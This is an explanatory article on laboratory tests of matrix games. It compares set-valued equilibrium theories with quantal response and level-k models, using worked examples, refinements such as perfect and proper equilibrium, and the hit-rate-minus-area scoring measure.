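# Set-valued equilibrium refinements against quantal response and level-k models: evidence from laboratory normal-form games

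## What does it mean to predict play in a matrix game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its simplest object is the matrix game, or normal-form game, which consists of a set of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a table of what each player earns under every combination of strategies. The players choose at the same time, without consulting each other.

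For more than half a century, economists have had volunteers play such games for money. The volunteers' choices are often far from the standard prediction, Nash equilibrium, and *M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2021) cites a long list of experiments that show this. Some models respond by assuming that players make mistakes (quantal response equilibrium) or reason only a few steps ahead (level-k). *M Equilibrium* and the later *S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) instead propose theories that predict a whole region of possible behaviour. Comparing what these approaches predict requires some vocabulary.

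### Beliefs, best replies and equilibrium

Goeree and García-Pola use the following small game, which will serve as a running example. Row's payoff comes first in each cell, Column's second.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Row plays B** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game is symmetric, meaning that it is the same for both players. They earn something only if they choose differently, and each would rather be the one who plays A.

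A player who picks A or B with certainty uses a pure strategy. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, for instance 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) gives two readings of these probabilities. The player may be randomising, or the probabilities may describe someone else's belief about what the player will do.

Suppose Row believes that Column will play A with probability p. If Row plays A, it earns 2 when Column plays B, so its expected payoff is 2(1 − p). If Row plays B, it earns 1 when Column plays A, so its expected payoff is p. Row's best reply is the strategy with the highest expected payoff given its belief. At p = 1/2, the best reply is A, which has an expected payoff of 1, compared with 1/2 for B. The expected payoffs are equal when 2(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 2/3. A is the best reply when p is below 2/3, and B is the best reply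 when p is above it.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per player, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. If xᵢ is player i's strategy, x₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone else and uᵢ player i's expected payoff, then uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) for every player i and every pure strategy a available to player i. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomize over their strategies.

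The running game has three equilibria. If Row plays A and Column plays B, Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. Either would get 0 by switching, so (A, B) is an equilibrium. By symmetry, (B, A) is another. In the third, each player chooses A with probability 2/3, which leaves both indifferent between A and B. They make the same choice and earn nothing with probability 5/9, and each player's expected payoff is only 2/3, less than even the worse-off player gets in the other two equilibria.

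In the laboratory, experimenters usually pair each participant with a different person every round, and Goeree and García-Pola point out that this makes it virtually impossible to coordinate on either asymmetric equilibrium, (A, B) or (B, A). Two friends who played the game every day would probably settle on one of them. But in the experiments every participant sees the table from Row's side, so nothing marks one member of a pair as the A player, and any understanding two people reach in one round is useless in the next. Each participant's better choice depends on the share of A choices in the whole room. A pays more if that share is below 2/3, B pays more if it is above, and nobody gains by changing if it is exactly 2/3. No individual has to randomise to produce that share, since two thirds of the people could always play A and the rest always play B. Nash had a similar interpretation, which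 van Damme describes under the name "mass-action", in which equilibrium results from short-sighted players learning over many repetitions. For these reasons the experimental papers mostly look at symmetric equilibria.

### Reading the choice simplex

If a player has two strategies, one probability describes their behaviour, so the possibilities lie on a line from 0 to 1. With three strategies, they fill a triangle called the choice simplex. We label the strategies R, B and Y (for red, blue and yellow), as Goeree and his co-authors do. Each corner stands for one strategy played with certainty. R has probability zero along the side opposite its corner, and its probability rises steadily towards the corner. At the centre, each strategy has probability one third. If a group of participants chose R in 20% of cases, B in 50% and Y in 30%, their average is a single dot, closest to the B corner.

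Three lines, each running from a corner to the middle of the opposite side, mark the points where two strategies are equally frequent. They divide the triangle into six pieces of equal area, each corresponding to one ranking of the strategies by frequency, such as B, then Y, then R.

The same triangle can hold beliefs. A point is then one player's probabilities for the opponent's choice, and the useful dividing lines are those along which two strategies have equal expected payoffs. Goeree and Louis discuss a symmetric game in which a player's own payoffs are these:

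| | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Y** | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a player believes the opponent will play R, B and Y with probabilities r, b and y. Strategy R always earns 1, B earns an expected r + 2b + 2y, and Y earns an expected 2b + 3y. The difference between B and Y is r − y, so the line r = y, from the B corner to the middle of the opposite side, splits the triangle into two halves. B is the best reply in the half nearer R, and Y is the best reply in the half nearer Y. R never beats B and ties with it only at the R corner, where the opponent is sure to play R. Even so, (R, R), (B, B) and (Y, Y) are all Nash equilibria, because each strategy is a best reply to itself, though R and B only tie for best.

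A single triangle is enough only when the game is symmetric and we consider only outcomes in which both players behave alike. It also makes a predicted region look larger than it is. Goeree and Louis warn that a region covering one sixth of the triangle covers only 1/36 of all the pairs of mixed strategies that two players could use.

### Equilibria that depend on certainty

This small game has three equilibria, one of which relies on a strategy that is never strictly the best, and that is awkward for a theory meant to predict play. Much of the work in game theory in the 1970s was on refinements, rules that discard some Nash equilibria as implausible. The usual starting point is a game by the German economist Reinhard Selten. A chain store, the Incumbent, has the only shop in a town, and an Entrant decides whether to open a rival shop. The Entrant's payoff is listed first.

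| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Entrant enters** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the Incumbent fights with probability f, entering earns the Entrant 3(1 − f) and staying out earns 2, so the Entrant should enter when f is below 1/3. In one equilibrium, the Entrant enters and the Incumbent accommodates. The game also has a family of equilibria in which the Entrant stays out and the Incumbent fights with some probability of at least 1/3. Neither player gains by deviating from these equilibria, since fighting doesn't lower the Incumbent's payoff as long as the Entrant stays out.

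van Damme tells the story as a sequence of moves and finds the fault in the threat: an Incumbent who actually faced a rival would get 1 from accommodating and 0 from fighting, and a sensible Entrant knows this. (The game often goes by the name of the chain-store paradox. Selten's paradox really concerned a store facing possible rivals in one town after another, where fighting the early ones looks sensible even though step-by-step reasoning from the last town forbids it. Played once, the game is not paradoxical.) In the matrix version there is no later moment at which to call the bluff, and the weakness has to lie in the Incumbent's belief. Fighting is a best reply only if the Incumbent is completely certain that the Entrant will stay out. Let the Entrant enter by mistake one time in a hundred, and fighting earns 1.98 against 1.99 for accommodating.

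Selten's remedy, from 1975, was to require that an equilibrium survive small mistakes, or "trembles". A perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies remain best replies along at least one sequence of ever smaller mistakes, in which every strategy always keeps some positive probability. A version in inequalities, set out by Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, goes through an intermediate step. Take a small number ε and a combination of mixed strategies x that gives every pure strategy positive probability. It is ε-perfect if, for every player i and any two strategies a and a′,

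uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) < uᵢ(a′, x₋ᵢ) implies xᵢ(a) ≤ ε.

In an ε-perfect equilibrium, players use every strategy with positive probability, but use any strategy that earns less than another with probability at most ε. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of these equilibria as ε shrinks to zero. In the chain-store game, the only perfect equilibrium is entry followed by accommodation.

Perfection doesn't restrict which mistakes are more likely, so some odd equilibria survive it. In the game with strategies R, B and Y, it removes (R, R), since any mistake at all makes B better than R. But it keeps (B, B), because B remains the best reply as long as r is larger than y, meaning that players who intend to choose B choose R by mistake more often than Y. Against an opponent who almost always plays B, choosing R lowers a player's payoff by about 1 and choosing Y lowers it by almost nothing, so keeping (B, B) requires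 assuming that players make the more harmful mistake more often.

The American economist Roger Myerson objected to exactly this. A proper equilibrium, which Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, introduced, replaces the condition above by a stricter one:

uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) < uᵢ(a′, x₋ᵢ) implies xᵢ(a) ≤ ε · xᵢ(a′).

Each worse strategy may now have at most ε times the probability of any better one. If ε is 0.01 and a player has three strategies of different value, the player uses the second best at most a hundredth as often as the best, and the worst at most a hundredth as often as the second best. Only (Y, Y) is proper under this condition. It rules out (B, B) because players must slip to R far less often than to Y, which makes Y a better choice than B.

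Myerson's example shows that whether an equilibrium is perfect also depends on strategies nobody should want to play. Two players each get 1 if Row plays T and Column plays L, and 0 if Row plays M or Column plays C instead. Only (T, L) is perfect. Suppose each player also has a third strategy. With the payoffs Dán (2025) lists in *Computational Game Theory*, both players get −9 when a third strategy is played against T or L, and −7 when it is played against anything else. If players who intend M and C slip to each of their other strategies with probability ε, M earns −7ε and T earns −8ε. Adding strategies that are never better than M or C therefore makes (M, C) a perfect equilibrium, though not a proper one.

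Myerson proved that every game has a proper equilibrium and that every proper equilibrium is perfect. Neither refinement rules out any equilibrium of the running game, because all three are proper. The two asymmetric equilibria are strict, meaning that a player who switches alone does worse, so they survive any sufficiently small mistakes. In the mixed equilibrium, both strategies already have positive probability and earn the same payoff, so the inequalities don't exclude it.

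### What happens in an experiment

The experiments behind M equilibrium and S equilibrium use similar procedures. In Goeree and Louis's sessions, sixteen people sat at computers and heard the instructions read aloud. They played each two-strategy game for eight rounds and each three-strategy game for fifteen, never meeting the same opponent twice in a game. Fifteen rounds is the maximum for sixteen people under that rule. Goeree and García-Pola ran smaller sessions, some online, with eight or nine people each. Three of their games lasted seven rounds, again without repeat opponents. The rest lasted fifteen rounds, which made repeat meetings unavoidable, though the design minimized them.

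In every round, each participant picked a row of the table and dragged bars to show the percentage chance they gave to each of the opponent's possible choices. The screen then showed the opponent's actual choice. The data therefore mix first impressions with experience, so a theory that fits the average over all rounds may not describe how people play a game they have never seen.

Participants earned money for good beliefs as well as for good choices. The computer selected one of the bars and drew two random points on it, and the participant could win a prize if the reported chance was closer to what happened (0 or 100%) than at least one of the two points. For someone who thinks the true chance is p and reports q, the probability of winning is

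p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²),

which is highest at q = p. With a true belief of 70%, an honest report wins 79% of the time and a report of 100% wins only 70%. Since there is just one prize to win or lose, honesty is the best policy for cautious people and gamblers alike. A random draw then decided whether the round paid for the choice or for the belief, so that nobody could use one to insure against the other. The sums were small. In the sessions of Goeree and Louis the belief prize of 60 points was worth 24 euro cents; those of Goeree and García-Pola paid about 27 Australian dollars per person on average, including a fee for turning up.

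### A strategy, a distribution or a set

Before such a session starts, a theorist could predict that everybody will play a single strategy, Y. This prediction is easy to check, and one participant who plays B refutes it, because it gave B probability zero. For some games, no such prediction is available. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, van Damme notes that any definite recommendation gives one of the players a reason to depart from it.

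The theorist could instead predict one probability distribution, such as A with probability 2/3 in the running game. Individual choices can then vary, and the test is whether the observed frequencies are close enough to the predicted probabilities, given the number of observations. Quantal response and level-k models also give predictions of this form once the researcher fixes their parameters.

The prediction could also be a set. This gives up the principle that "a rational prediction should be unique", from which Nash began his own argument for equilibrium. The set may be a list of strategies that players might use, without their frequencies. In the running game, that list would contain both A and B and exclude nothing. The set may instead be a region of the choice simplex, such as the prediction that between one half and two thirds of all choices will be A. That prediction excludes five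 sixths of the interval from 0 to 1, and the choices of a roomful of participants could easily prove it wrong.

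## How do quantal response and level-k models reach their predictions?

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) and the level-k model explain departures from the Nash prediction differently. In a QRE, players know how often others choose each strategy but respond imperfectly to that knowledge, whereas level-k players respond well to beliefs that are usually wrong. The game in the running example is small enough to work out both predictions by hand.

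### Noisy replies to correct beliefs

The idea of noisy choice comes from psychology. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, trace it to experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter. They seldom erred when the difference was large, and did little better than a coin toss when it was tiny. Economists put expected payoff in the place of brightness. Under the usual version, the logit rule, a player chooses strategy a with probability

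P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)),

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a given the player's belief, and the sum runs over all the player's strategies b, including a. The rationality parameter λ (lambda) measures how strongly choices respond to payoffs. With two strategies, the odds of choosing A over B are exp(λ × A's payoff advantage). If A earns one unit more than B, a player with λ = 1 chooses A about 2.7 times as often as B, and a player with λ = 5 chooses it about 148 times as often. At λ = 0 the player ignores payoffs and picks every strategy equally often. As λ grows without limit, the player approaches a best reply.

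The noise can come from moods or tastes as well as mistakes. Suppose each player adds a private random amount to the expected payoff of each strategy and then picks the strategy with the highest total. If these amounts are independent draws from the extreme-value distribution, the choice probabilities follow the logit rule exactly, and a larger λ means smaller random amounts.

So far this describes a single person's choice. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, turned it into a theory of games by having players take each other's noise into account. In the running game, if others play A with probability p, A earns 2(1 − p) and B earns p, so A's advantage is 2 − 3p. A symmetric logit QRE is a value of p that solves

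p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2 − 3p))).

The p on the right is what players believe, and it must match the p on the left, which is what they do. The solution is therefore a fixed point, a value that the formula returns unchanged. With λ = 1, if players expected A half the time, its advantage would be 0.5 and they would choose it 62% of the time, so their belief would be too low. If they expected 62%, the advantage would shrink to 0.13 and they would choose A only 53% of the time. Belief and behaviour agree at 57%. Each λ has exactly one fixed point, because the right-hand side falls as p rises.

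| λ | Chance of A | A's payoff advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| no limit | 0.67 | 0 |

As λ rises, players respond more strongly to a payoff difference that is itself disappearing, and the chance of A approaches the Nash value of 2/3 without ever passing it. (When λ is above about 1.4, the game also has asymmetric solutions, in which one player leans towards A and the other towards B. Random matching rules these out in practice, just as it rules out the asymmetric Nash equilibria.)

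McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE always exists and that the logit version approaches Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes. In almost every game, the path of solutions that starts from uniform play at λ = 0 leads to a single Nash equilibrium, so it can also be used to select among equilibria.

The value of λ depends on the units of payment. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) point out that adding a constant to every payoff leaves a logit QRE unchanged, but multiplying every payoff by a constant changes it. Doubling all the payoffs in the running game has the same effect as doubling λ, so an estimate of λ from one experiment is of little use in another unless both express payoffs in the same currency.

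### What every regular QRE has in common

The logit rule is popular largely because it is convenient. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey asked what follows from weaker assumptions. They call a response rule regular if it meets four conditions:

- Interiority: every strategy has positive probability, whatever the payoffs.
- Continuity: probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- Responsiveness: raising the expected payoff of one strategy, with the others fixed, raises its probability.
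- Monotonicity: a strategy with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability than one with a lower expected payoff.

A regular QRE is a fixed point of such rules. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) showed that a QRE with freely chosen disturbances can match any behaviour in any game, so some restriction of this kind is necessary.

In the running game, the four conditions confine the probability of A in any symmetric regular QRE to between 1/2 and 2/3. If players chose A more than two thirds of the time, B would have the higher expected payoff, and monotonicity would require them to choose B more than half the time, which is a contradiction. If they chose A less than half the time, A would have the higher expected payoff, and they would have to choose it more than half the time, which is also a contradiction. The logit rule already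 reaches every point in between, so other regular rules add no predictions here. With three strategies they usually add many, because the logit solutions form a curve in the choice simplex while the regular ones can fill an area around it.

Continuity and monotonicity together also imply that players choose two strategies with the same expected payoff equally often. This is easiest to test with identical strategies. Suppose an experimenter adds an exact copy of B as a third strategy for each player in the running game. In any regular QRE, players use B and its copy equally often. They also choose A less often, because noisy choices can now fall on either of two versions of B. At λ = 1, A's share falls from 0.57 to 0.47. In the symmetric Nash equilibria, A keeps its share of 2/3, and players may split the rest between B and its copy in any way.

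Correct beliefs are a further restriction, and a demanding one. Each player has to know how often others will choose each strategy, mistakes included, when those choices depend in turn on what the others expect. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey that favours level-k, call this reasoning "doubly taxing" compared with ordinary equilibrium reasoning. Players could also learn the frequencies by experience, without any such reasoning. Either way, the requirement rules out some behaviour that looks quite natural. Goeree and García-Pola illustrate this with a symmetric game in which a player's own payoffs are these:

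| | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| **B** | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| **Y** | 80 | 100 | 40 |

Let r, b and y be the frequencies of the three strategies. B can't be the most common choice, whatever the noise rule. If it were, Y would earn more than R, by 20(b − r) + 30y, so players would choose Y more often than R. Y would then also earn more than B, by 20(y − r), so players would choose Y more often than B, which contradicts the assumption that B is the most common choice.

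Goeree and García-Pola report that laboratory participants chose B 88% of the time and R and Y 6% each. When R and Y are equally common, B and Y earn the same, so participants gave up essentially nothing by choosing B. A regular QRE fails here because it would require them to choose Y as often as B.

### Fitting lambda to laboratory data

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the logit model to data from several existing experiments by maximum likelihood, picking the λ that makes the observed choices most probable. In one of these experiments, run by Jack Ochs, subjects played a lopsided version of matching pennies. Row earns 4 if both players choose their first strategy, 1 if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. Column earns 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match.

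In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays each strategy half the time, because Row's mixture must leave Column indifferent and Column's payoffs are symmetric. Row's prize of 4 affects only Column's mixture. Column plays the first strategy one time in five, which keeps Row indifferent. The prediction for Row is odd, because subjects can see the 4 on the screen. In any regular QRE, Row plays the first strategy more than half the time, and Column plays it between 20% and 50% of the time.

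Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, recomputed McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates. The percentages are the shares of first-strategy choices.

| Rounds | Row, observed | Row, fitted | Column, observed | Column, fitted | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 30.1% | 3.31 |
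| 49–52 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 28.5% | 20.0% | effectively infinite |

For 48 rounds, Row leaned towards the large prize, as QRE predicts and Nash equilibrium doesn't, and in the third block the fit is nearly perfect. The last four rounds are more awkward. Row's share fell below one half, where no regular QRE can follow, and the estimate of λ ran off to the Nash end of the curve. Taken literally, an infinite λ means flawless best replies, but here it only marks a bad fit. A quicker method, which computes expected payoffs directly from the observed frequencies, gives λ = 0 for the same rounds, or pure randomness. (Turocy couldn't reproduce the log-likelihood that McKelvey and Palfrey reported for the first block, −1747 against his −2796. The figures agree if the block contains 1,280 pairs of choices instead of the 2,048 he assumed. The estimates of λ depend only on the percentages, so they are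 unaffected.)

Small samples make λ hard to estimate precisely. Turocy simulated players of this game with a true λ of 1.5, and estimates from 50 plays ranged from 0 to 5.2.

More encouragingly for the model, one value of λ can sometimes fit two games. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, use an experiment by Cooper and co-authors on a game like the running one, with prizes of 6 and 2 instead of 2 and 1. Participants chose the less favourable strategy, the counterpart of B, 37% of the time. The symmetric Nash equilibrium predicts 25%, and the logit QRE with λ = 0.4 predicts about 40%. With the same λ, the model predicts roughly 22% cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that Cooper and co-authors ran under the same matching procedure, where they observed 20 to 25%. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey warn that there is no general reason to expect a λ to hold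 for other participants and other payment rules.

These results help explain why QRE became a standard tool. It shifts the Nash prediction in the direction that people depart from it, usually with a single extra parameter. It also gives every choice a positive probability, so one unexpected choice can't refute it. Bland and Turocy (2024) note that one of its original purposes was to let researchers estimate behaviour in games when play departs from Nash equilibrium.

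### Thinking a few steps ahead

Level-k models do not require beliefs to be correct, so their predictions do not depend on finding a fixed point. They start from level 0, a player who picks every strategy with equal probability. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is at level 0 and best replies to that, a level-2 player best replies to level 1, and so on. There may be no actual level-0 players, in which case level 0 is only a level-1 player's first guess about what others will do.

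In the running game, a level-1 player expects the opponent to play A half the time, so A is the best reply. A level-2 player is sure that the opponent will play A and therefore plays B, which earns 1 instead of 0. A level-3 player is sure that the opponent will play B and therefore plays A. At higher levels, odd-level players continue to play A and even-level players B.

The prediction for a roomful of people depends on how many there are at each level. If the researcher can choose these shares freely, the model fits everything. To match a room in which 83% of choices are A, put 83% of people at level 1 and 17% at level 2. One remedy is to assume that levels follow a Poisson distribution, in which the share of level k is

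e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

and the single parameter τ (tau) is the average level. Half of the level-0 players choose A, as do all players at odd levels. The odd levels of a Poisson distribution add up to (1 − e^(−2τ))/2, so

chance of A = e^(−τ)/2 + (1 − e^(−2τ))/2.

With x = e^(−τ), this becomes 1/2 + (x − x²)/2. The term x − x² is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so the chance of A peaks at 5/8 when τ = ln 2, or about 0.69. The chance is 1/2 at τ = 0, where everyone randomises, and approaches 1/2 again as τ grows, because the odd and even levels balance. Poisson level-k therefore puts the chance of A between 1/2 and 5/8. This lies entirely inside the range of regular QRE, so QRE can explain any result in this game that Poisson level-k can.

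The peak also requires half of the players to be at level 0, but the estimates that Crawford and colleagues survey usually put that share at or near zero, with most people at levels 1 and 2.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, a level-2 player best replies to a mixture of levels 0 and 1 in their true proportions, rather than assuming that everyone else is at level 1. A level-3 player does the same with levels 0, 1 and 2. With Poisson levels, a level-2 player in the running game expects A with probability (1/2 + τ)/(1 + τ). This is above 2/3, making B the best reply, only if τ is above 1/2. At τ = 1.5, level 2 plays B, which lowers the probability of A that higher levels expect. Levels 3 and above all expect A less than two thirds of the time, so they play A. The total probability of A is then 0.64, compared with 0.59 for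 Poisson level-k at the same τ.

Camerer and co-authors recommended a τ of about 1.5. Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten datasets on two-player games and estimated τ to be between 0.51 and 0.59, with 99% confidence. The disagreement hardly matters in the running game, because their lower values still give A a probability of about 0.62.

In level-k, payoffs matter only through the chain of best replies that starts from uniform beliefs, so the model predicts the same play in two games with the same chain. Suppose the prize of 2 in the running game becomes 9. Level 1 still plays A and level 2 still plays B, so the level-k prediction stays the same for any given mix of levels. But the symmetric Nash equilibrium moves from 2/3 to 9/10, and the upper limit of the regular QRE moves with it. The cognitive hierarchy model also responds. At τ = 1.5, level 2 switches to A because it doesn't expect A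 often enough to give up a chance at 9, and the predicted share of A rises to 0.89. Goeree and García-Pola built a pair of three-strategy games to test this property of level-k. In both games, level 1 chooses Y and every higher level chooses B.

### The experiments behind level-k

The best-known evidence comes from *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), in which groups of 15 to 18 people each picked a number from 0 to 100. The person closest to a fixed fraction of the group's average won 20 German marks. If the fraction is one half, a player who expects an average of 50 should pick 25, one who expects others to pick 25 should pick 12.5, and so on towards 0, the only Nash equilibrium.

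In the first round with this fraction, nobody chose 0. The average was 27 and the median 17. Almost half of the choices lay between 11 and 15, near two steps of reasoning, or between 21 and 30, near one step, although these ranges contain only 15 of the 101 whole numbers. Results were similar with a fraction of two thirds, where the clusters moved as the theory predicts. At most a tenth of participants reasoned three or more steps. Reasoning two steps also brought participants close to the winning number, since half the average was about 13.5.

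Nagel's groups played four rounds, and the numbers they chose fell towards 0. But the typical participant didn't reason more deeply with practice, since two steps from the previous round's average remained the most common depth. Crawford and colleagues argue that no reasonable version of QRE produces the separate spikes in the first-round data, though they add that one choice per person reveals little about how that person reasons.

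Other experimenters therefore gave each participant many games. Crawford and colleagues describe an experiment from 1994 in which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson had 40 people play a series of symmetric three-strategy games without learning the results. The statistical analysis assigned 35 of them to one type with at least 90% probability: 18 to level 2, 9 to Nash equilibrium with noise, and 8 to level 1. (Their level 2 replied to a noisy level 1, an early mixture of the two approaches.)

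In their follow-up, *On Players' Models of Other Players*, Stahl and Wilson (1995) got rather different results. They included a "worldly" type, who best replies to an estimated mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players, and classified 17 people as worldly and just one as level 2. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the worldly type fits noise, since its beliefs depend on parameters that Stahl and Wilson estimated from the same data. They may be right, but the result shows how much the number of people assigned to each level depends on which types the researcher includes.

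In *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (1998) studied how participants searched for payoffs as well as what they chose. They hid the payoffs of 18 games behind boxes on a screen, let participants open one box at a time, and recorded the order. These searches can help identify a player's type because a level-1 player, for instance, doesn't need the opponent's payoffs. Most participants played the equilibrium strategy when they could find it by eliminating inferior strategies in one or two rounds, but far fewer did so when it took three rounds or circular reasoning. The searches broadly supported the types that the choices suggested.

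Costa-Gomes and Crawford later produced the sharpest classification, using 16 two-person guessing games. Of 88 participants, 43 matched one type's exact guesses in at least seven games: 20 at level 1, 12 at level 2, 3 at level 3, and 8 playing equilibrium. With hundreds of possible guesses, matching that often by luck is very unlikely.

These many-game experiments all withheld feedback, because level-k is mainly a model of how people approach a game they haven't seen before. McKelvey and Palfrey intended QRE for experienced players too, with λ rising as they learn. Goeree and his co-authors did give participants feedback in their sessions, so participants could correct the mistaken beliefs that level-k assumes.

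## Why predict a set, and how can a set be scored against a point?

Researchers usually estimate the λ of a logit QRE from the data instead of fixing it beforehand. In the running game, this lets the model match any share of A between 1/2 and 2/3. If 60% of the choices in a room are A, some λ predicts exactly 60%, and the researcher can report a perfect fit.

Goeree and García-Pola base their case for set-valued theories on how researchers fit models that predict a point. A QRE needs a response rule and a level-k model needs a distribution of levels, and researchers usually choose these after collecting the data, to get the best fit. Each candidate model predicts a point, but together the candidates predict a region. Readers see only the best-fitting point, which looks accurate and very precise. Goeree and García-Pola would rather state the region at the start and count its size against the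 theory.

The size of the hidden region depends on which models the researcher was prepared to consider. The region of all regular QRE is fairly easy to compute, but Goeree and García-Pola concede that it may include predictions from models nobody tried. In practice, Haile and colleagues found, applications of QRE nearly always used the logit rule, whose predictions in a three-strategy game form a curve with no area. Researchers have more freedom in how they apply the rule, since some studies estimate one λ for all games, some one per game and some one per player. Without a plan registered before the experiment, nobody else can tell which of these options the researcher was prepared to use.

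A curve can also be less restrictive than it looks. Haile and colleagues cite a three-strategy game from McKelvey and Palfrey's paper, in which one of Row's strategies risks a loss of 15. Once λ passes a threshold, Row almost never uses that strategy in a logit QRE. That leaves one number to predict, the share of the remaining probability that Row gives to each of the other two strategies. By varying λ, the one free parameter, the researcher can match nearly any division in which the equilibrium strategy is at least as common as the other.

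Predicting a region also requires fewer assumptions than predicting a point. Suppose one group's choices fit the logit rule and another group's fit only the probit rule, in which the noise follows a normal distribution. Goeree and Louis point out that a theory that predicts the whole region can explain both groups, though neither rule alone can explain both. Such a theory also allows some participants to be noisier than others.

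### Outcomes that a test would accept

Suppose a researcher does commit to a single prediction, say that A will have a share of 2/3, and then collects 120 choices. Nobody would reject the prediction because 79 people chose A instead of 80. A common way to decide how much deviation to allow is the G test, which compares the predicted probabilities pₐ with the observed frequencies fₐ of N choices:

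G = 2N Σ fₐ ln(fₐ/pₐ).

G is zero when prediction and data agree exactly. With two strategies and the usual 5% significance level, the researcher rejects the prediction if G exceeds 3.84. Any number of A choices from 70 to 89 passes, which is 20 of the 121 possible totals. That is about one sixth of the line, the same share that the whole range of regular QRE covers.

Goeree and García-Pola point out that researchers generally ignore these acceptance regions when they judge a model's success. They show that with 120 observations, the logit curve for one of their three-strategy games widens into a band. Even a single point at the triangle's centre would have an acceptance region covering about 6% of the triangle.

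I would not put too much weight on this as an argument for sets, however tempting the comparison is.

Acceptance regions shrink as the amount of data grows. With 1,200 choices, the region around 2/3 shrinks to about 5% of the line, while the range from 1/2 to 2/3 stays the same size. Sets also need an allowance for sampling error, because if the true share of A is exactly 2/3, about half of all samples will have a larger share. A researcher who applied the same G test to every point between 1/2 and 2/3 would accept anything from 50 to 89 A choices out of 120, which is a third of the line.

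### Noise that can match any behaviour

The hidden region is largest when the researcher may choose any noise distribution. It then includes every pattern of choices in which each strategy has positive probability, by the theorem of Haile and colleagues.

A choice by one person shows how this works. Option A pays nothing and option B pays one dollar. Goeree and Louis give a method that leaves B's payoff unchanged and adds a random disturbance to A's, equal to 2 with probability p and −2p/(1 − p) otherwise. The disturbance averages zero, so it doesn't seem to favour either option. With p = 0.9, it is 2 nine times in ten and −18 one time in ten. Whenever it is 2, A looks better than the dollar, so the person chooses A 90% of the time. Varying p can produce any other frequency between 0 and 1.

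Only one option has noise in that example, but Haile and colleagues have a second construction in which both disturbances have the same distribution. The numbers from −10 to 10 run clockwise around a circle, so that 10 and −10 meet. B's disturbance is a point drawn at random from the circle, and A's is the point two units further clockwise. Each disturbance is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle. A's is two units higher than B's unless the step crosses the point where 10 meets −10, which happens 10% of the time. That two-unit advantage outweighs the dollar, so the person again takes nothing 90% of the time.

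In a game, the other players' observed choices determine the expected payoff of each strategy, so each player faces a one-person choice of this kind. The researcher picks a disturbance for each player that reproduces that player's frequencies. Since everyone's beliefs equal the observed frequencies, the result is a QRE.

Regular QRE excludes both constructions, because monotonicity requires people to choose the dollar more often than they choose nothing. Monotonicity holds whenever the disturbances are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The disturbances on the clock face aren't exchangeable, because A's is always the one two units ahead. Goeree and Louis conclude that monotonicity makes the critique "vacuous", and prove that all regular QRE together cover at most a sixth of the possible outcomes in almost every game with three strategies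 per player.

Haile and colleagues said that their theorem was not a critique of QRE itself, and they discuss regular QRE as one promising way to test it. They argued that a good fit is informative only to the extent that the added assumptions rule out some outcomes. Exchangeability is one such assumption, and it can fail for ordinary reasons, for instance if two strategies are similar and people tend to misjudge both in the same way. Haile and colleagues also recommend simulating the range of outcomes QRE could produce in a game before judging its fit, which is close to what Goeree and García-Pola want.

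### Hit rate minus area

Once a theory's region is known, its size has to count for something, or the theory that predicts everything would always win. The usual solution comes from research on bargaining. Selten and Krischker (1982), in *Comparison of two theories for characteristic function experiments*, dealt with experiments in which players form coalitions and divide what each coalition can earn. Theories of such bargaining often predict a range of agreements. The measure of predictive success that they developed is

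m = r − a,

where r is the hit rate, the share of observations inside the predicted set, and a is the area, the set's size as a share of all possible outcomes. The best possible score is 1 and the worst is −1. A theory that predicts everything scores 0, as does one that predicts nothing.

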